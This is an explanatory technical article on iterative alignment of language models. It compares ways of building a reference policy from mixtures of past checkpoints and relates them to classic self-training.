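# Training language models against a mixture of their own past versions in iterative alignment

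## What is a reference policy, and why use the model's own past?

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a large body of text. Post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer or that pass a correctness check. Much of this work, usually called alignment, runs in rounds. In each round, the current model produces responses, a judge scores them, and an update shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. The updated model then starts the next round.

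In this setting, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The base policy π_0 is the model before the first round, and the iterate π_t is the policy at the end of round t. Almost every method also uses a reference policy, which supplies responses to learn from or is a distribution that the new policy should stay close to. The reference is usually the base policy or the latest iterate, but a few researchers have built it from several earlier iterates, so that each round trains the model against a mixture of its past versions.

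### One training loop

An early version of the loop comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They took Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The result serves as π_0. A round then went like this:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
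2. π_0 wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. π_0 also graded those responses from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, three times over, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The best and worst responses to a prompt became a training pair, unless their grades tied.
5. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained a copy of π_0 to favour the better response in each of 3,964 pairs. That copy is π_1.

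π_1 then wrote and graded the responses for the next round, which yielded 6,942 pairs and π_2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for π_0 to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Some of that may be length, since the average response more than doubled in size and judges tend to rate longer answers higher. No new human label entered the training once the rounds had begun, so a flaw in the model's grading could pass straight into its successor.

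### The objective and its solution

Behind the DPO step lies an objective that much of the field shares. It asks for high reward r(x,y), a number for how good a response is, without a large departure from the reference π_ref:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. β is the weight on this penalty, so a larger β means smaller steps, and with β = 0 nothing ties the policy to its starting point. The formula originated in optimal control, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its use for language models back to 2019. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model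 is accurate only on responses similar to those it has seen, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy has a closed form. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition, the objective for a prompt x becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the objective is largest when the KL term is zero, which means π = π*.

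Take a prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

For β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives the policy in the table. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a KL divergence of 2.30, so its net value would be −0.30. The reference policy has a net value of 0.50, and the best policy has 0.77.

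Because the reference probability is a multiplier, it is hard to make a response likely if the reference almost never gives it. If the reference gave A a probability of 0.65, B 0.349 and C 0.001, C would end below 0.5% at β = 1 despite having the highest reward. This is a problem of coverage, the degree to which one distribution gives non-negligible probability to the responses another would produce.

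DPO follows from the same formula in a few lines. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, puts the probability that people prefer a response y_w to a response y_l at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In that difference the term with Z(x), which is very expensive to compute, cancels. A trainable policy π can now stand in for π*, and the loss on one pair is

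L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This loss needs no separate reward model, but it includes the reference's log-probabilities for both responses. In the example, suppose C is the winner and A the loser. The margin inside σ is 0 for a policy identical to the reference. For the best policy at β = 1, it is log(0.34/0.10) − log(0.28/0.60), or about 2, which is the gap in reward. With a different reference, the same policy would have a different margin, and the update would produce a different policy.

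### Sampler, anchor, teacher

Papers use the word "reference" for distributions with quite different roles. One is the sampler, which generates the responses used as training data. Another is the anchor, which is π_ref in the KL penalty and the DPO loss. A third is the teacher, which supplies token probabilities for the trained model to match.

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the starting model is both the sampler, which generates the response pairs, and the anchor, from which the loss measures distance. Different policies can easily fill these two roles. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, takes winning responses from a human-written dataset and losing ones from the previous iterate. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that SPIN's released code samples the losing responses from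 an equal mixture of the last two iterates, while the loss anchors to the last one alone.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that works directly with preference probabilities. Its best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the sampler. The anchor, π_ref, multiplies the exponential, whereas the sampler affects w(y) inside it by determining which responses y is compared with.

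Responses can also be sampled from checkpoints older than the last round. In the self-rewarding loop, both responses in a pair come from the latest iterate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found with Llama 3.1 8B that the score gap between them shrank ninefold over the rounds, which leaves DPO little to learn from. They therefore included the base policy's responses among the candidates for the worse response, using a single early checkpoint and only as a sampler. They also took better responses from a temporary, further-trained copy of the current model. With both changes, the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was 29.44%, against 19.69% for plain self-rewarding on a similar compute budget. Because the comparison combines the two changes, it doesn't show how much the old checkpoint contributed.

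Teachers belong to distillation, the training of one model to imitate another. In its on-policy form, as *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it, the model in training writes the responses and the teacher's next-token distributions supervise them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, put a teacher and an anchor into one objective. The reward is λ times log π_teacher − log π_ref, and the penalty is the KL divergence from π_ref with weight 1. Up to a constant, the solution is

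log π = λ log π_teacher + (1 − λ) log π_ref

At λ = 1 the anchor cancels out and the student matches the teacher. When λ is below 1, the student ends up between the teacher and the anchor. So a past version of the model used as the teacher is a target, while one used as the anchor only adds a penalty for moving away from it, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

A reference policy can be confused with the policy that generated the training responses. When an update reuses responses from an older policy, it reweights each one by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, stress that this correction for the sampler is separate from anchoring, even when one checkpoint serves both purposes.

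### The trouble with the usual anchors

*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that anchoring to the initial fine-tuned policy helps to retain general capabilities, while anchoring to the previous iterate limits the size of a single step. In the three-response example, with β = 1 and the base policy as a fixed anchor, every round of exact optimisation returns the same policy, with probability 0.34 on C. If π_1 becomes the anchor instead, the second round multiplies by exp(r) again and gives the table's policy for β = 0.5, with 0.66 on C. After t such rounds, π_t is proportional to π_0 · exp(t · r/β), so limiting each step does not limit how far the policy eventually moves from π_0.

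Engineers have met the same limit in long runs of reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss until policy updates dwindle, so it periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. *One-Way Policy Optimization for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) replaces the reference at the end of every iteration, on the grounds that an improved policy turns the initial reference into "an outdated lower bound". Both use a single recent checkpoint rather than a mixture of past versions.

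Huang and colleagues prove that keeping the base policy as the reference and lowering β can fail badly. They construct a prompt for which the base policy gives the best response with probability at least one in six. With the base policy as the reference, gradient ascent on the objective makes that probability exponentially small even as average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to prevent this drop. Resetting the reference to the latest iterate lets β stay large, and the number of steps then grows only polynomially. The failure case is artificial, and the full guarantees for resetting hold for a simplified class of policies built on fixed features. The analysis also assumes that the reward is correct.

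That assumption about the reward matters a lot. Suppose the judge in the example overrates B by 2 points every time. At β = 1, the first round gives B a probability of 0.82. A second round anchored to π_1 raises this to 0.95 and cuts C to 0.04, whereas a second round anchored to the base leaves B at 0.82. Errors that vary from round to round partly cancel in the exponent, but a steady bias keeps growing. Fu and Xue (2026) argue in *TPMM-DPO* that something similar happens in DPO with noisy preference labels, because a policy that has learned wrong preferences becomes the next anchor and its bias enters the next loss. But bias does not always accumulate. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) derives conditions under which repeated self-rewarding corrects itself and the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds.

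The latest iterate may also have lost abilities it had before training, which is called forgetting. In the self-rewarding experiment, the AlpacaEval win rate doubled between π_0 and π_2, but accuracy fell from 35.48% to 31.86% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and from 57.51% to 53.13% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with such tasks. This explanation is plausible because the KL penalty averages over the training prompts and constrains the policy on other prompts only indirectly. Once π_2 becomes the anchor, the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that has already become less accurate on some tasks.

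Averages can hide some of the loss because gains offset it, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts question by question and corrects for lucky guesses. The loss is also uneven. In tests on legal-domain post-training, *CapTrack* (2026) found drops of around 9% in multilingual robustness after DPO, and of up to 29.4% after instruction fine-tuning.

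Mixing past iterates is a proposed compromise between relying on an outdated base and relying on a faulty latest version. Fu and Xue observe that early checkpoints tend to keep stronger language skills while intermediate ones balance those skills against alignment, so they average the weights of the checkpoints so far, in learned proportions, and use the result as the anchor. Alami and colleagues draw losing responses from a mixture of the last two iterates or of all of them, and their anchor blends the latest iterate with the base policy. Both methods should reduce the effect of an error peculiar to one round and keep some probability on responses that only older versions would give, but they also keep some probability on old faults. Averaging also can't remove an error that every round repeats, such as the lean toward B in every iterate after π_0 in the example.

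## How can several past iterates be combined into one reference?

Suppose a developer has saved K earlier policies, π_1 to π_K, which may include the base policy, and gives them weights w_1 to w_K that sum to one. An arithmetic mixture averages the policies' probabilities, and a geometric mixture averages their log-probabilities. A parameter average is a single model whose parameters are an average of the saved policies' parameters. A replay buffer keeps old responses instead of old policies. The formulas below omit the prompt x, which stays fixed. An "evaluation" means running one model over one response.

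| Construction | Drawing a response | Log-probability of y | Storage | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mixture | Pick one policy at random and let it answer | log Σ w_i π_i(y), K evaluations | K models | Sampler, anchor, teacher |
| Geometric mixture | No cheap exact method | Σ w_i log π_i(y) − log Z, K evaluations, Z unknown | K models | Anchor; sampler or teacher only in a token-by-token version |
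| Parameter average | As with any model | As with any model, one evaluation | One model once the averaging is done | Sampler, anchor, teacher |
| Replay buffer | Pick a stored response | Not available | Text | Sampler |

### Arithmetic mixtures

A developer can sample from π_arith(y) = Σ w_i π_i(y) by picking policy i with probability w_i and using it to generate the whole response. Splitting a batch among the policies works just as well. At iteration 3 of their self-play runs, Alami and colleagues took a third of the losing responses from each of the three earlier policies. Only one checkpoint has to be in memory at a time, and generation takes no more compute than with a single model.

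Sampling from an arithmetic mixture means picking one policy at random for the whole response, rather than a new one for every token. If one iterate always answers in English and another always in French, the mixture gives an answer entirely in one language, while switching at every token gives a jumble of both. The mixture's next-token distribution is a weighted average of the policies' distributions, with weights that change as the response grows. Policy i's weight becomes proportional to w_i times the probability that π_i gives to the text so far, so after a few French words nearly all the weight is on the French policy. A teacher built from an arithmetic mixture has to use these updated weights.

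Computing log π_arith(y) requires evaluating y under all K policies. The result lies between the largest value of log w_i + log π_i(y) and that maximum plus log K. Log-probabilities of long responses often differ by tens of units between checkpoints, so an arithmetic anchor mostly measures distance from whichever old policy assigned the response the highest probability.

The main drawback of using several past iterates is the storage they require. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ten of them take 160 GB. DPO reduces this burden because each round's training pairs exist before training begins, so each checkpoint can score them once and only the scores are needed after that. Online reinforcement learning produces new responses at every step, so all K policies have to stay available to score them. Low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices trained while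 the base weights stay frozen, also reduce storage, since all the iterates share one base model.

Some algorithms also return an arithmetic mixture as their final output. The version of iterative Nash preference optimisation in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) returns the uniform mixture of all its iterates, so deploying it requires keeping every iterate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which trains a policy to win comparisons against an opponent policy, cites the burden of storing and sampling many policies as a reason to avoid the full mixture. Its main algorithm instead uses a geometric mixture of the current policy and one fixed reference.

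### Geometric mixtures and sums of KL penalties

The geometric mixture is

π_geo(y) = (1/Z) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i), where Z = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i)

It arises when a developer penalises the new policy for leaving each of several old ones. Written out, the weighted sum of those penalties is

Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = Σ_y π(y) [log π(y) − Σ_i w_i log π_i(y)]

The term log π(y) appears only once because the weights sum to one. By the definition of π_geo, Σ_i w_i log π_i(y) equals log π_geo(y) + log Z. Substituting this gives

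Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = KL(π ‖ π_geo) − log Z

Z is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when all the policies agree, so −log Z measures their disagreement. Because −log Z does not depend on π, maximising reward under K penalties gives the same policy as maximising it under one penalty toward π_geo, and the solution is proportional to π_geo(y) · exp(r(y)/β). *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this for any number of references. An earlier method used a lower bound on the objective, which led to a harmonic mean of the references.

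Alami and colleagues combine two policies, with weight α on the latest iterate and 1 − α on the base policy. A round usually starts from a copy of the latest iterate, where the KL divergence to that iterate and its gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore pulls only toward the base policy at first, with weight β(1 − α). *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* updates its mixture after every gradient step, so the penalty toward the current policy never has any effect, and the algorithm keeps only the penalty toward the fixed reference.

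The geometric mixture is a convenient anchor because neither DPO nor reinforcement learning needs the value of its log normalizer, log Z. In the DPO loss, log Z cancels between the two responses, just as log Z(x) does. In reinforcement learning, log Z only shifts the objective by a constant.

With the KL divergences reversed, the same exercise leads to the arithmetic mixture:

Σ_i w_i KL(π_i ‖ π) = KL(π_arith ‖ π) + a constant

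The reversed divergence averages over the old policies' responses, so it becomes large when π gives a tiny probability to a response an old policy would often give. The usual penalty averages over π's own responses, so dropping an old response altogether can increase it only a little.

If every round exactly maximises the same reward and uses the previous iterate as its reference, π_t is proportional to π_0 · exp(t · r/β), so averaging the iterates' log-probabilities only averages their values of t. The uniform geometric mixture of π_0, π_1 and π_2 is therefore π_1, and the three checkpoints give the same reference as π_1 alone. The arithmetic mixture gives a new distribution. In the three-response example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, it is about (0.32, 0.32, 0.37), while π_1 is (0.28, 0.38, 0.34).

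Real judges make different errors in different rounds. An error from round 1 persists in every later iterate, so it has a weight of T/(T + 1) in the uniform geometric mixture of π_0 to π_T. An error from round T appears only in the last iterate, so its weight is 1/(T + 1). The mixture therefore damps recent errors well but early ones poorly.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies similar algebra to a single aligned model and its starting point. A geometric mixture with weight α on the aligned model is the best policy for a KL weight of β/α, so one can try different penalties without retraining.

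### A skill that only one iterate has

Suppose π_1 gives responses A, B and C the probabilities (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) and π_2 gives them (0.01, 0.90, 0.09). With equal weights, the arithmetic mixture is (0.455, 0.455, 0.09). For the geometric mixture, the geometric means are √(0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095 for A and for B, and 0.09 for C. Dividing by their sum, 0.28, gives about (0.34, 0.34, 0.32). The geometric mixture therefore makes C almost as likely as A or B, although both policies gave it a probability of only 0.09.

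Suppose A is a correct solution that π_1 had learned and π_2 has forgotten. With two policies, both mixtures keep A fairly likely. The difference is larger when fewer of the iterates have the skill. If one iterate has the probabilities of π_1 and nine have those of π_2, A gets 0.099 in the arithmetic mixture and 0.023 in the geometric one. If each mixture is then used as the anchor, with β = 1 and a reward of 2 for A and 0 for the other responses, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.45 with the arithmetic anchor and 0.15 with the geometric one. An arithmetic mixture never gives a response less than w_i times its probability under π_i, but a single policy with a probability near zero can bring the geometric mixture close to zero.

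The same property is useful when A is a mistake. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe geometric mixtures as consensus-seeking and arithmetic ones as coverage-seeking. They point out that an arithmetic mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can't beat the best member. A geometric mixture can, if its members agree on right answers and make different mistakes. In tests such as writing database queries and solving school arithmetic problems, consensus-seeking combinations generally did better than averaging probabilities. However, those tests combined two prompts or two different models. Successive iterates of one model probably share more mistakes, so there would be less to gain from combining them.

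### The token-level sampling problem

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its next-token probabilities. The numerator of the geometric mixture is a product over tokens as well. Let a(v | prefix) = Π_i π_i(v | prefix)^(w_i) be the weighted product of the policies' probabilities for a next token v. These values do not sum to one, so a token-by-token sampler divides them by their sum, z(prefix). Over a whole response, this gives

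π_tok(y) = Π_k a(y_k | y_<k) / z(y_<k)

where y_<k is the text before token k. The true mixture has the same numerator but a single denominator:

π_geo(y) = Π_k a(y_k | y_<k) / Z

The two distributions are equal only if the product of the z values is the same for every response. In general it isn't, because z is small wherever the policies disagree about the next token.

For example, suppose two policies generate two tokens, and both start with P or Q, each with probability 0.5. After P, their distributions are identical, so z = 1. After Q, one policy gives R a probability of 0.9 and S 0.1, and the other reverses these, so z = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Token-by-token sampling starts with P half of the time. In the true mixture, the totals for P and Q before normalization are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so P has a probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. To choose the first token correctly, a sampler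 would have to account for how much the policies differ over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 continuations of ten tokens.

Chan and colleagues compared whole-response and token-level products using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They combined its distributions for two prompts, one about a favourite physicist and one about a favourite author, to favour people who are both. They then scored 200 completions under each product and compared the scores with GPT-2's probabilities for a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-response product and 0.090 for the token-level one. The token-level product gave too much probability to generic completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because bland opening words are likely under both prompts even when the full sentence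 is not.

Many researchers use the token-level geometric mixture, π_tok, even though it differs from the true mixture. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* samples its opponent's responses from π_tok and leaves the difference for later work. π_tok is simple to calculate. Each model outputs a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and Liu and colleagues prove that averaging the logits and then normalising gives exactly π_tok. With two models, this doubles decoding time and memory. Unlike an arithmetic mixture, it also requires all the models to be loaded at once.

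Alami and colleagues instead tried to learn a sampler for the true mixture using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a sampler to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. The score was π_latest(y)^α · π_0(y)^(1−α), which doesn't need to be normalised. In each iteration they fine-tuned the latest iterate of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 1,000 prompts for ten epochs with a low-rank adapter. They tried prompts from a web-text corpus and from the dialogue data they used for self-play. Performance fell from iteration 1 onward. They attributed this to the details of the GFlowNet fine-tuning, so we can conclude little from the failure about whether an accurate geometric sampler would help.

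Sequential Monte Carlo, which Chan and colleagues use, needs no extra training. It grows several partial responses side by side. In the version for geometric mixtures, it samples each response's next token from the token-level mixture and multiplies that response's importance weight by z. From time to time, it drops partial responses with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. In the two-token example, responses that begin with Q would get a weight of 0.6, which is exactly the correction they need. The result approaches the true mixture as the number of partial responses grows. Chan and colleagues used ten partial responses, so combining two policies takes about twenty model evaluations per token, which is a lot for a training round that needs 100,000 responses.

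### Parameter averages

Averaging the network weights avoids these difficulties because the result is an ordinary model. It can generate responses, score them and supply next-token probabilities with the compute and memory of one model. It remains unclear, however, what distribution the averaged model represents.

The simplest method is to average the checkpoints uniformly, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most basic form of model merging. Fu and Xue learn the proportions instead. They freeze all the checkpoints so far and train one number per checkpoint, which a softmax turns into positive weights that sum to one. The training objective raises the merged model's probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It also includes a bonus for spreading the weights out, because without it they tended to collapse onto a single checkpoint.

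An exponential moving average (EMA) combines past iterates without storing each one. After each update, the averaged weights become ρ · θ_EMA + (1 − ρ) · θ, where θ is the current weights and ρ is a decay factor just below one. With ρ = 0.99, about 63% of the total weight lies on the last 100 updates. Those updates may all belong to one training round, so an EMA need not reach back to earlier rounds. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) use an EMA as the anchor in reinforcement learning. They show that if the gradient is nearly constant and the steps and β are not too large, the gap between the current and averaged weights settles at a fixed size. Both sets of weights then keep moving at the same speed, so an EMA anchor slows the drift away from π_0 but does not stop it.

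Zhang and Ba also apply the KL penalty to each token separately, so a token isn't penalized for the divergence of later ones. Under such a penalty, the sum-of-KLs identity holds for each token, and the equivalent single anchor is π_tok. For whole-response penalties, such as the one behind DPO, the equivalent anchor is π_geo.

If the checkpoints are close together, their logits change almost linearly with the weights between them, so averaging the weights nearly averages the logits, and the averaged model approximates π_tok. *Rewarded soups* (2023) derives a similar result for model predictions in general, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights. Arithmetic and geometric mixtures also barely differ when the checkpoints are this close. This fits the view in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that an EMA is a reasonable first-order approximation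 to a mixture of past policies, though with no guarantee.

When two models' weights are far apart, averaging them can fail completely to approximate a mixture of their policies. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b to get a logit. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, so every mixture of the two policies is that same policy. But the average of the weights, (0, 0), outputs zero for any input. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a failure in a simulated running task, where two control policies were trained from the same initial weights, each for a teacher with different preferences. None of the policies produced by interpolating between them was an adequate compromise. The researchers suggest that weight averaging works only while the models stay in a region where interpolating between their weights gives other good models.

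Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run are a more favourable case because they all start from the same pretrained model and usually stay close to it. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that averaging the weights of a 7-billion-parameter chat model and its starting point gave a usable model that performed worse than averaging their logits. A developer who needs a particular mixture can check the approximation by comparing the weight-averaged model's next-token probabilities with those of the intended mixture on a sample of prompts.

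### Replay buffers

A replay buffer stores responses generated by earlier policies. If round s contributed n_s of the N stored responses, drawing one at random is like sampling from an arithmetic mixture with weights n_s/N, restricted to the stored prompts and responses. At about four bytes of text per token, 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each need around 400 MB, a small fraction of the size of an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly notes that, when preference data is collected over several rounds, sampling again from every earlier policy would amount to reusing the existing data but would use more resources.

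Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, combine a buffer with an EMA. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt with a good response from a dataset and cut a segment out of the response at a random point.
2. Let the EMA model rewrite that segment, and attach the original ending.
3. Store the result in the buffer as the losing response, next to the original as the winner. The oldest entries leave the buffer as new ones come in.
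4. Draw a batch from the buffer, train the current policy on it, and update the EMA.

The algorithm selects an entry with probability inversely proportional to the number of times that entry has been used. This favours recent entries, so the effective mixture leans toward newer versions of the model. The losing responses also include human or third-party text, so strictly speaking the buffer does not sample from a mixture of past policies.

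A buffer can't serve as an anchor or a teacher, because both roles need a model. A developer could save each response's log-probability under the policy that wrote it, but an anchor has to score every response in the training pairs, including new ones, and a teacher has to supply probabilities for every possible next token.

### When the sampler and the anchor are different mixtures

Arithmetic mixtures are easy to sample from, and geometric ones arise naturally from KL penalties, so a training round can draw responses from an arithmetic mixture while using a geometric one as the reference. Alami and colleagues combine them this way but call this kind of arrangement inconsistent, because standard DPO draws its responses from the reference itself.

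In the example with ten iterates, an arithmetic sampler produces A, the old skill, about 10% of the time, but a geometric anchor gives it a probability of only 2.3%. Self-play fine-tuning treats every sampled response as a loser, so A would appear as a negative example about four times as often as it would if the samples came from the anchor. Unless the human-written answers also contain A, training would push its probability below the already low 2.3%. In the example with two iterates, by contrast, C has a probability of 32% under the geometric anchor but makes up only 9% of the arithmetic samples, so the loss contains little information about a response that is common under the anchor.

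With accurate preference labels and unlimited data, DPO would reach the same optimum under any sampler that gives every response nonzero probability. Results for limited data place stricter requirements on the sampler. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* bounds the error that remains after n comparisons, but its algorithm draws both responses of each pair from the geometric mixture, for which there is no efficient exact sampling method.

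There are several ways to make the roles match. A parameter average can fill both without special treatment. So can π_tok, which is a proper policy with computable log-probabilities, although it is not the DPO anchor that follows from the sum-of-KLs identity. Alami and colleagues suggest using the arithmetic mixture for both roles as future work, but note that the KL penalty would be harder to interpret. It would be a single penalty toward π_arith rather than a sum of separate penalties toward each old policy. It is unclear whether the mismatch does much harm in practice, since their mixed sampler improved on sampling from the latest iterate alone even with a geometric anchor.

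## How does this relate to classic self-training?

In self-training, a classifier learns from a small set of labelled examples, predicts labels for unlabelled ones, and trains on those predictions as if they were correct. Researchers have studied this since the 1960s. Iterative alignment also turns a model's output into training data, so some of the older findings apply to it. Which ones apply depends on whether a past version serves as sampler, anchor or teacher.

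### The classic procedure

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the standard steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled examples.
3. Keep the predictions with the highest confidence, which are known as pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the original labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Repeat until no unlabelled examples remain or no prediction passes the confidence threshold.

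The selection in step 3 matters because a classifier trained on all the predictions at once would perform just like the first one. A high threshold admits fewer wrong labels, but it relies on confidence scores that can be biased when the labelled set is small.

In 1965, Henry Scudder analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern in noisy signals. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges to the best possible detector. If it learns from its own decisions instead, it doesn't converge to that detector, but in practice it performs almost as well.

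Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied self-training to words with two meanings. One test used 7,538 occurrences of "plant". Of these, 82 were labelled as living plants because "life" appeared nearby, and 106 as factories because "manufacturing" did. A classifier trained on those 188 examples found further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment", and used them to label more of the text. Over several rounds, it labelled most of the collection, and accuracy in tests exceeded 96%. Because a word almost always keeps one meaning within a document, Yarowsky could also correct a label that differed from others in the same document, a check that did not depend on the classifier.

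Deep learning researchers adopted the method in 2013 under the name pseudo-labelling. According to *Investigating the Effect of Intraclass Variability in Temporal Ensembling* (2020), the network in this version renews its labels at every epoch, or full pass through the data. Xie, Luong and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019). Their first network, the teacher, labelled 300 million images. A larger network then trained on both the real labels and the pseudo-labels, with random distortions that made its task harder than the teacher's, and became the teacher for the next round. This approach reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, 2 points above the previous record.

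### Labels from an average of past models

All of these methods take their labels from one model at a time. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, instead average the predictions that a network has made over its training so far. For each image, they store a vector Z of class probabilities and update it after every epoch:

Z ← ρZ + (1 − ρ)z

Here z is the network's latest prediction, and ρ is the decay factor, as in an EMA of weights. Since Z starts at zero, they divide it by 1 − ρ^t after t epochs. The training loss combines the usual classification loss on labelled images with the squared difference, on all images, between the network's current prediction and the stored average.

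This uses an arithmetic mixture of past versions as the teacher. It takes little storage for images, because 50,000 images with ten classes need only 500,000 numbers. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single response of 1,000 tokens would need 50 million.

Temporal ensembling updates each target only once per epoch, which is slow for a large dataset. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) instead average the network's weights, making the teacher an EMA of the student that is updated after every training step. They set ρ to 0.99 early in training, when the student improves quickly and its old weights soon become outdated, and to 0.999 later.

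Both pairs of researchers tested their methods on photographs of house numbers. The table gives error rates in percent. In the "Current network" column, the training target is the current network's prediction under different random noise, so comparing this column with the last two shows the effect of including past versions.

| Labelled images | Labels only | Current network | Temporal ensembling | Mean Teacher |
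|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | – | 4.35 |
| 500 | 16.88 | 6.83 | 5.12 | 4.18 |
| 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| 73,257 (all) | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 2.50 |

Past versions helped a lot when labels were scarce and not at all when every image was labeled. The benefit also varied with the dataset, and it was slight on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. With 4,000 labels, the error was 12.16% for temporal ensembling and 12.31% for Mean Teacher, compared with 12.36% for the current network in Laine and Aila's experiments.

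### Filtering and retraining a language model

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applies self-training to Google's PaLM 2 models with a method called ReST-EM. In each round, the latest version of the model generates 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A program discards every solution with a wrong final answer and keeps at most ten per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the remaining solutions, and the fine-tuned model generates the solutions for the next round. Because the filter checks solutions against known answers, it is more reliable than the confidence threshold used in classic self-training, although it can still keep solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

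The larger model solved 41.9% of the test problems after three rounds. One round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repetition helped slightly more than extra data. On APPS, a smaller set of programming problems, the second round made the model worse, probably because it overfitted. Singh and colleagues also compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the latest iterate. The two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data. Restarting keeps the new model close to π_0 without a KL penalty.

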